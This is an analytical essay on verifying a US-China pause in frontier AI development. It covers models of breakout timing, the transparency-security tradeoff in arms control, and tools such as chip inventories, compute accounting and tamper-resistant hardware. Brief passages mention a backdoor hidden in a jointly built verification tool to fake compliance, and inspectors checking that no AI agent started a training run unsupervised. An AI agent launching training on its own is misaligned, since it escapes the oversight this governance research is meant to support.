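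Time runs out sooner when the rivals are more alike. Gan's baseline follower does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and gets the rest of its progress from diffusion. A follower that relies more on its own chips and less on diffusion catches up sooner, because its own research, unlike diffusion, doesn't slow as the gap closes. If its research matches what about 7% of the leader's compute would support, the last date for an agreement is month 8.0. At about 18% it is month 2.5, and at 50% no agreement is possible even at the start.

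China is probably closer to the second of these cases than to the baseline. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI chips* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%. That gives China about 14% of the American total, which would put the date between months 2.5 and 8.0. The comparison is rough because it includes all the AI chips in each country, not just those available for frontier research, and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

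A shorter lead also reduces the time to respond. In the formula for T*, halving the lead has the same effect as doubling the follower's own research. A leader only three months ahead would therefore begin the pause roughly where a leader six months ahead would be after a year, and T* would fall below the critical window about a year earlier, around month 7. The best Chinese open-weight model lags by about three months. If China has both more compute and a smaller gap than Gan assumes, an agreement might not be possible at his baseline monitoring cost. Halving that cost could make one possible, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, while even a follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to close a six-month gap.

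### How fast compute is growing

Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months means that it quadruples every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, which is a doubling time of 8.7 months. Running Gan's equations with that figure, and fitting them to the same lead and catch-up time, moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to about month 26. (The same calculation reproduces his result of month 10.9 for a three-month doubling.)

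Other measurements are closer to his assumption. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a fourfold increase each year. But OpenAI has grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the leading companies could run out of share to gain within a few years, and their growth would then slow towards that of the total supply.

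The right measure depends on who might cheat and how. A government that could order every data centre in the country to join a secret project would draw on the national stock, so the slower rate seems the better measure. But if AI agents do most of the research, the better measure may be the capacity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, slightly faster than Gan assumes.

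These figures all describe either the whole world or American companies, but the follower's catch-up time depends on its own chips. If export controls keep China's compute growth below America's, its catch-up time will fall more slowly than in the model. A pause would also change how fast both countries buy chips, but the direction is hard to predict. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to expand, while a government that fears a breakout might stockpile chips. Gan treats compute growth as given, which leaves out both reactions.

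### How well the clock holds up

In Gan's baseline, the follower wins a strategic victory as soon as it overtakes the paused leader, even though the leader still finishes first in his simulation. He says this time limit applies where even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a state could use it before either side reached the final level of capability. One such use might be a cyberattack that did lasting damage.

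If only finishing first counts, the danger comes from the leader. Gan fixes the leader's window at 12 months in the main example, but he also gives a formula for how it would shrink as compute grows. That formula puts the end of the agreement at month 22.8 if a breakout succeeds only by completing the whole course of development. If 12 months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement ends at month 12.4. The agreement has a time limit under either definition of success, but the date changes, and the country with reason to worry may change too.

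The risks of catastrophe matter more. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under these risks, the leader would not respond to a breakout at the start of a pause. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart development becomes credible. An agreement can work from then until month 10.4. Two governments that began such a pause would have to get through the first six months without deterrence.

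A lower risk doesn't make the agreement last longer either. If full-speed development has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but both governments will pay less for monitoring because avoiding a race is worth less to them. The agreement lasts until month 0.1 at the baseline cost and until month 5.3 at half that cost. Both sets of simulated risks therefore give a much shorter agreement than the hand-picked risks, under which it lasts until month 18.9. At Gan's monitoring cost, a long pause seems to require that both governments fear a race, but not so much that they would refuse to start one in response to cheating.

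Gan also analyses each review date separately and holds the payoffs fixed. The payoff from mutual compliance is based on the pause running to its end. Governments that foresaw it failing in month 19 would expect less from it at the start, and might refuse to sign or begin to cheat sooner. But the prospect of further agreements could make them more willing to comply, as in the repeated games above. He leaves these effects to future work, along with false alarms.

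In the model, secret programmes speed up only because of chips and more capable AI models. Iran's experience with centrifuges suggests that research could also speed them up. If safety research during a pause teaches companies to train models more efficiently, catch-up times will fall even if nobody adds chips.

### Designing an agreement for a shrinking window

Gan's first recommendation is to shorten the allowed response time as the pause goes on. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to be able to find any violation within a year, and the follower starts a secret programme at month 12 of a two-year pause. If inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the treaty's requirement, but the follower overtook the leader after 8.61 months. A better rule would require detection and restart together to take less than 12 months at the start of the pause, less than 8.6 after one year, and less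 than 5.7 after two. To keep the same deterrent effect, monitoring would have to be 40% more intense after one year than at the start, and slightly more than twice as intense after two.

Gan also suggests scheduling the restart earlier. A follower can overtake a paused leader only if the pause lasts longer than the catch-up time. In the baseline, the critical date is month 18.9 and the catch-up time at that date is 6.9 months, so a pause due to end by about month 25.8 would end before any breakout after the critical date could overtake the leader. The month 25.8 figure is an inference from Gan's numbers, and cheating late in the pause could still narrow the gap. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for five years.

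A shorter pause might be nearly as safe as a longer one. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a mutual race, 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%, and the case for ending the pause then is much weaker.

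Gan's model has public review dates, which the parties to an agreement could use to correct its assumptions. At each review, they could count the chips installed since the last one, recalculate the catch-up time, and decide whether to pay for more monitoring, shorten the pause or end it. This too is an inference, based on how much the catch-up time depends on compute growth. Epoch AI's range of estimates shows that this growth is hard to forecast, and an inspection schedule fixed for three years would rely on a single assumed rate.

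The most direct remedy would be to limit the growth of compute as well as its use in training. Gan doesn't model a joint cap, but his equations show what one could achieve. If both countries froze their stock of chips when the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, both at the start and two years later. Even a limit that let compute double every year instead of every six months would delay the end of the agreement until about month 42, after a 36-month pause had finished.

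According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the Iran deal limited how many advanced centrifuges Iran could deploy in years 11 to 13, so that its total enrichment capacity would stay level as better machines replaced old ones. An AI treaty would likewise have to limit total computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would let each side replace old chips with faster ones.

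Besides burdening customers, such a cap would deprive chip makers and data centre builders of much of their growth. It would also keep a follower at a fraction of the leader's chip stock, which Beijing might reject. The calculation would cover only the chips inspectors knew about, so a hidden stock would shorten the real catch-up time without changing the official estimate, just as secret centrifuges would have invalidated Iran's one-year breakout estimate.

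## What inspection reveals besides compliance

An inspector who counts a country's AI chips to work out how long it would need to catch up also learns how much computing power it could use in a war. Inspecting one training run could show how a leading laboratory works, or where a data centre is vulnerable to sabotage. Information that proves compliance can also expose a state's secrets and weaknesses, a problem political scientists call the transparency-security tradeoff. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

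### Two requirements for a deal

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Their failure to agree is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, though a state can always let its rival inspect it. If inspectors could go anywhere without notice, they would discover a violation at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse to allow such inspections.

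In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The monitoring state either attacks, which here includes sanctions, sabotage and an arms build-up of its own, or offers a way to divide whatever the two are disputing.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it can pay a cost k to try to arm in secret. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and then everyone knows about it.
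4. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state finds out about it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

What the inspectors see can also help the monitoring state in a later conflict and hurt the state that admitted them.

A deal has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, which means that arming must be risky enough for the monitored state to prefer compliance:

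δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k.

Here δ is the discount factor, and S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal. N is the value of a conflict to the monitored state once it has armed, and P is what that state gets if caught. The left side is the probability that an attempt to arm is detected, multiplied by the reward at risk. The right side is the expected gain from arming, minus its cost.

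The second requirement is security. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. If A(τ) is what it would get by attacking with the inspectors' knowledge, and V is what the other state gets without a deal while still unarmed, then

A(τ) + λN + (1 − λ)V − k/δ ≤ 1 / (1 − δ).

The right side is the total value of the dispute, at one unit per round. The terms after A(τ) are what the monitored state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and tried to arm. When the two states' alternatives are together worth more than the total, no division can keep both in the deal.

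Some invented numbers show how the requirements can collide. With δ = 0.9, the dispute is worth 10 in all. A conflict would destroy 1 and leave each state with 4.5. An attempt to arm costs 0.3 and succeeds 20% of the time, and a conflict is then worth 8.5 to the state that armed. Without inspectors, the monitoring state never detects a failed attempt. Suppose that complete openness, which makes detection certain, would shift one unit of a conflict's value from the monitored state to the monitoring state, and that partial openness would shift it in proportion. The first requirement becomes

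0.9(0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.18(4 + τ) − 0.3, so τ must be at least 44%.

The second becomes

(4.5 + τ) + 1.7 + 3.6 − 0.33 ≤ 10, so τ can be at most 53%.

A deal is possible here, but only just. The range depends on how much openness gives away:

| Units that complete openness would shift | Least detection that assures compliance | Most detection that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 100% |
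| 1 | 44% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 36% |

In the last row, no level of monitoring works. The range closes at about 1.14 units, or about a tenth of everything in dispute. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and find that a severe tradeoff on either side is enough to prevent a deal.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the tradeoff (the first row), some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however much a state could gain by cheating. Perfect monitoring would expose an attempt to cheat immediately, and the other side would respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so signing would not weaken it militarily. Such a fast response is doubtful for an AI pause, because a state that has halted its own programme needs time to restart it. Coe and Vaynman also assume there are no false alarms and, unlike Gan, treat the running costs of inspection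 as negligible.

### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed international inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic enemies try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and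 on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

This is good evidence that the tradeoff influenced Iraq's behaviour, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that without the tradeoff there would have been no war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes a school of scholars who think the war's purpose was to preserve and extend American hegemony. If they are right, a clean report from the inspectors might not have prevented the war.

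Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers another explanation for Iraq's conduct. Both revealing more about its past weapons and continuing to deny them made an end to sanctions unlikely. The leadership also had trouble controlling the subordinates responsible for carrying out its policy. On this account, safer inspections would not have been enough, because Iraq also needed to believe that honesty would be rewarded. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state complies only if its rival offers it something in return.

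### Warships, armies and missiles

The great powers limited battleships between the world wars but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to inspections. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship through its ordinary sources, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. But a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to making bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that intrusive inspections could verify limits on armies and air forces, and France insisted on such inspections.

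Britain refused to accept inspections for itself. Its stocks of war material had run down, and in 1933 the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how little Britain had, it might stop believing the British promise to defend it against Germany. A government whose AI data centres were less capable than it claimed might also keep inspectors out to hide that weakness.

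A rival explanation is that states wanted to restrict offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman looked for this motive in conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions, and found little sign of it. Governments raised the distinction, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Both superpowers recognized the tradeoff early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would also put American secrets at greater risk. The best evidence comes from the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, because the weapons were the same in both. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then realized it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second, it asked for access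 to a single production plant, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the arrangement good enough, and the two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. They concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Leaders who already wanted a treaty had a reason to reach that conclusion, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The political will to make a deal may have caused the change of mind as much as it resulted from it.

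The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites, while *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes it mostly to changes in the missiles. By 1962, American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans could tell the two apart and stopped asking for inspections. The two explanations are compatible, since both better satellite pictures and more distinctive missiles make missiles easier to identify.

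### Which technologies can rivals inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how its users develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability raises the minimum amount of monitoring that is sufficient, because inspectors need to see more. High integration lowers the maximum amount that is safe, because what inspectors see reveals more about other things.

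Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies this way and compared the results with the record of negotiations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones: almost no agreements |

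Biotechnology shows why the last group is so difficult. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in this group, still has no standing system of inspections. Nuclear plants can also have both civilian and military uses, since a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it for a bomb. But they tend to be separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspecting one reveals little else.

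Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the last group, because military and civilian AI may differ only in their code and because armies and companies will use it for almost everything. They were extrapolating, since AI was not one of the technologies they classified. A data centre is also easier to observe than a program, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists detectability among the main technical arguments for controlling AI through compute.

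How data centres compare with other inspected technologies depends on what the treaty limits. Under a cap on total computing power, inspectors need to know which chips a country has, a task somewhat like counting warships. Under a ban on large training runs, they need to know what the chips are doing. A forbidden run may look much like permitted work from outside, so in this case a data centre is more like a fermenter. Under either limit, military and civilian uses are highly integrated, since the same building may serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

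Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think an agreement on superintelligence could work even with an imperfect tradeoff between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. This makes sense if governments do face a trust dilemma, because inspectors would then need to see less and could stay further from a state's secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

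The tradeoff limits how much inspection states will accept, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington was asking for seven. Both sides saw a use for inspectors because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The governments also disagreed about procedures and wording. They never settled on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

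Mark Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. A simple calculation shows why no expert could have supplied the right number. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. A seismologist can work out those figures, but whether 28% is enough depends on how much risk a government will accept and how much it thinks its rival could gain from five tests.

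Daley takes the general point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Scientific evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Her example, in Daley's account, is muffling a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how easily a state could do it in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the muffling would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

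Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role, arguing that hawks can block a treaty only because the tradeoff leads the other side to refuse the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. But a determined opponent can always ask for more, since no inspection system rules out every imaginable violation. An AI agreement would leave plenty of room for such demands, because governments would have to decide how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how soon they must detect it, and how to add up a run that a developer has divided among several companies. Some objections would reveal real flaws, and others would come from people who opposed any agreement.

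### When better analysis makes agreement harder

AI could also help inspectors by searching satellite images or spotting odd patterns in a data centre's records. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, nevertheless concluded that AI would make arms control agreements less likely overall. A state that admits monitors wants to limit what they collect and to be sure that they respect the limit, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A host can decide which rooms a human inspector enters, but cannot control where the inspector looks or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is safer for the host than an inspector, but AI analysis is riskier than either, because the host cannot tell which harmless detail will become revealing once a computer combines it with others. The monitoring state could explain its algorithms to reassure the host, but that would reveal its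 own secrets.

Daley argues that in AI agreements these problems make one another worse. Better analysis exposes more violations, but it also reveals more from the same data. Regular reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power consumption, hiring and satellite pictures, they might reveal when its next model is due. A state that fears such inferences will restrict access. Its rival then becomes less certain of its compliance, domestic critics demand stronger proof, and the rival asks for more access, which increases the original fear. The monitored state must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data it hands over today.

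The United States demanded more transparency from Iraq, the regime resisted, and the Americans took its resistance as a sign of guilt. In the missile talks of the 1980s, by contrast, the United States reduced its demands, and the Soviet Union became more willing to meet them.

Better analysis doesn't have to narrow the range for a deal, either. In the example with two requirements, the range depends on how much a state gives away for each increase in the chance of detection. If analysis doubles both what monitors detect and what they infer, they can get the same assurance from half the access, while learning the same amount about the state's secrets. Daley's loop therefore requires inference to improve faster than detection. That is plausible, because inference can draw on everything a government collects, but Daley doesn't measure improvement in either. Better analysis also helps a government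 learn more without inspectors, and a state no longer has reason to keep inspectors away to protect a secret that its rival can already work out from satellite pictures.

### Monitoring that yields only the answer

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitors should learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile plant is an encouraging precedent. The filter doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier table, complete openness causes a loss of 1.5 units, and reducing that loss to 1 is enough to make a deal possible.

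The technology to verify AI compliance without exposing other information is not ready. The ideal tool would be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A practical check should also take far less work than the original computation. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers have found limits on such shortcuts for some kinds of computation, even when privacy doesn't matter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes relying on repeated computation and physical monitoring until zero-knowledge proofs become viable. Daley cites a method that reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

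Others are more hopeful. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules for AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judged that serious efforts could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cautions that industry's existing work is unlikely to protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes another risk, that one side might hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance.

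Even a working filter would leave some difficulties, because the information needed to check compliance is sometimes itself the secret. To recalculate catch-up times during a pause, governments would need to know how fast each side's stock of chips was growing, which military planners would also want to know. A device could report only whether the catch-up time was still above an agreed minimum, but both governments would then have to trust a formula whose inputs they couldn't see.

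A filter is also least useful after an alarm. With Gan's payoffs, a government should be about 79% sure of a violation before it restarts its own programme, and a bare report that something is wrong may leave it much less sure. Its inspectors would need to look more closely, so the accused state would have to give them more access just when relations were at their worst. If that state refused, its rival would have to decide whether it was hiding a violation or protecting a secret, as the Americans had to with Iraq.

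Both governments could have a neutral body carry out the closer inspections and promise to report only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the tradeoff in principle, but American intelligence infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which were supposed to be neutral.

Finally, a filter controls only the data that passes through it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explicitly leaves out tracking chips and searching for hidden data centres. For those tasks, each government would depend partly on its own satellites and spies, and no filter can restrict what it infers from them.

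## What inspectors could measure in AI development

How much inspectors need to see depends on what a treaty limits, and negotiators have often chosen to limit what is easy to see. The US-Soviet agreement of 1972 on long-range missiles froze the number of launchers, mainly underground silos and missile tubes on submarines, which each side could count by satellite. It did not limit warheads, which would do the damage but were out of sight on top of the missiles. By 1975 the United States had replaced single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with Minuteman III missiles, which carried up to three warheads each. This raised the number of warheads those silos could launch from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher.

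An AI treaty poses the same choice. The danger comes from capability, which no satellite can photograph, so negotiators would have to limit something that stands in for it. Ideally outsiders could see it, it would rise in step with capability, and it would give warning while there was still time to respond. Each candidate falls short somewhere:

| What a treaty could limit | Can outsiders see it? | Does it track capability? | How soon does it warn? |
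|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and production | Fairly well, with access to factories and sales records | Loosely | Months or years before a model exists |
| Large data centres | Yes, but not what they are doing | Loosely | During construction |
| Declared training runs | Only with access to records or hardware | Fairly well for the text-prediction stage, poorly for later stages | During the run |
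| Research activity | Only from inside the company | It drives capability, but nobody knows by how much | Possibly before any large run |
| Tested capability | Only with access to the strongest model | Most directly | After the model exists |

### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They assume the cheat is a well-resourced state, which is the right assumption for a treaty between the United States and China. An inventory would work roughly like this:

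1. Each government declares its AI data centres. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.
2. Chip makers hand over records of what they have produced and sold.
3. Auditors compare the chips produced with the chips counted.
4. Analysts look for undeclared sites in satellite images and electricity data.

The comparison with production records comes from *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a guest commentary that argues for doing all of this with existing means.

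The inventory has to be precise, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the records show that a country has received a million chips. Inspectors count 960,000 and find paperwork for 25,000 that have been scrapped, which leaves 15,000 missing. If each can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. A discrepancy of 1.5% is therefore enough to matter, though it could also be a bookkeeping error. Auditors can discover it before the run starts if they compare the records often enough.

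Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. Step 2 is harder in China because foreign companies' sales records don't cover the chips China makes for itself, so the Chinese government would have to open its chip factories to auditors.

Chips might also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This would spare a government most of the visits, and it might reveal only the region a chip is in. But each chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if somebody extracts that key. The method would also need better protection against tampering than chips have now, and either newly made chips or an extra processor beside the old ones.

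Counting chips gives inspectors early warning, but it is a crude measure of capability because better algorithms allow developers to train more capable AI on the same chips. Treaty drafters would have to keep lowering the chip limit, using estimates of algorithmic progress that the two governments might not agree on.

### Data centres from the outside

A large AI data centre is hard to conceal because of the electricity it uses. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove and infrared sensors may detect. Satellites can also photograph the building, its cooling plant and its power lines during construction, often a year or more before the first training run.

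The United States and China already have satellites that could help monitor AI development. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged American intelligence agencies to learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it, much as the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. IFP expects verification to rely heavily on intelligence if governments strike a deal before better tools exist.

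Satellites and power data are best at detecting the largest sites. Many factories and ordinary data centres use 28 megawatts, so power use alone doesn't identify a site that trains AI. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over several locations, so they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Observing a known data centre from outside can't show whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

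### Checking what the chips have done

Inspectors can track computing time the way an accountant tracks money, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors check that the records are true. The operator then shows that too little computing time is left unexplained for a violation to have taken place.

Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations by accounting for chip-hours. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a forbidden run needs about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 20,000 such chips has 175 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors confirm that 106 million of these, or 60%, went to permitted work, too few remain for a forbidden run. The share they must confirm rises with a country's total computing power. Ten such data centres have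 1.75 billion chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run could draw on all ten, so inspectors would have to account for 96%.

Inspectors don't have to repeat all that work to check the records. They can pick a few pieces at random, run them again and see whether the results match. In the example with ten data centres, a violator would have to falsify about 4% of its records to cover a forbidden run. If a re-run always exposes a false record, the chance of finding at least one among n random pieces is

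1 − 0.96ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 75 pieces. The operator has to hand over its records before it knows which pieces the inspectors will choose. The computing cost is tiny, but the re-runs use real company data and models, so they need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak. Nobody has built one, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

Three other methods would need less access to the work itself:

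- **Metering.** Devices attached to a data centre's equipment record a few measurements, such as power use, from which software infers the type of work. IFP lists this among the main candidates. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could settle the matter against a determined state, unless inspectors also had temporary access to the code so that they could learn what each type of work looks like.
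- **Limits on connections.** Inspectors divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging adjustments to its parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is a terabyte every time, while a long written answer to a customer takes a few kilobytes. Slow connections therefore allow the answers but make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.
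- **Hardware that attests to its use.** A secure processor sits beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Engineers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which technicians could fit it to existing chips.

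To rely on attesting hardware, each government has to believe that the other hasn't built in a weakness at the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip whenever their outputs differ. It also proposes a detailed examination of one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one of them with a probability of 63%. With 10,000 compromised devices, enough for a large training run, discovery would be almost certain, but with 100 the probability would be under 10%. Sampling at this rate would therefore be likely to expose a large secret programme, but would probably miss violations that need only a few chips.

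All these methods work less well for the later stages of training, when much of the computation looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Developers now add much of a model's capability during these stages.

### How ready the tools are

As of August 2026, IFP judged that none of the technical methods was mature. It listed metering, secure mechanisms in chips, spot checks that re-run computations, and AI inspectors. The AI inspectors would read sensitive records, report only whether a company had kept the agreement, and then have their memories wiped. Most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world were working on the subject.

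The two years that Scher and Thiergart estimated for a FlexHEG had nearly passed by then. They were estimating how long the work would take once it was funded, so they may still be right, but such estimates are little help in predicting when a tool will be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* puts the same kind of condition on its "few years". It assumes the worst about the technology and the politics, and still finds that inspectors could check some agreements with existing hardware, while others would require major investment in new equipment for data centres.

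The research would be cheap by the industry's standards. According to IFP, a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to provide such clusters, run prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. In one competition, teams would sign mock agreements and win money for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the tools against people with a reason to defeat them, which laboratory trials seldom do. The precedent is Project Vela, in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

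Installing the hardware everywhere would cost far more, and no good estimate exists. *International Security Applications* gives 5% or 10% of a chip's price as examples of an acceptable surcharge, not as estimates of the hardware's cost.

Until verification tools are ready, governments can grant inspectors access instead. Scher and Thiergart make this point about inspections in general, and IFP agrees, though with less enthusiasm. It expects that a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and warns that without better tools "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. A shutdown is easy to verify, but it is much harder to verify that a data centre still serving customers and running safety research is doing nothing forbidden. A treaty that allows this work therefore needs better tools than one that requires shutdowns.

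### Research inside the companies

A limit on automated AI research would directly affect the acceleration that worries the companies' employees, but inspectors can observe research only from inside the companies. The AI Frontiers commentary proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work in the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether each was meant to improve capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and check that no agent started a training run by itself.

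The commentary points out that companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, so the system needs no new inventions. It accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that states can steal those secrets anyway. That argument is unlikely to reassure a government worried about what inspections expose. Even with complete access, inspectors would still have to interpret what they saw.

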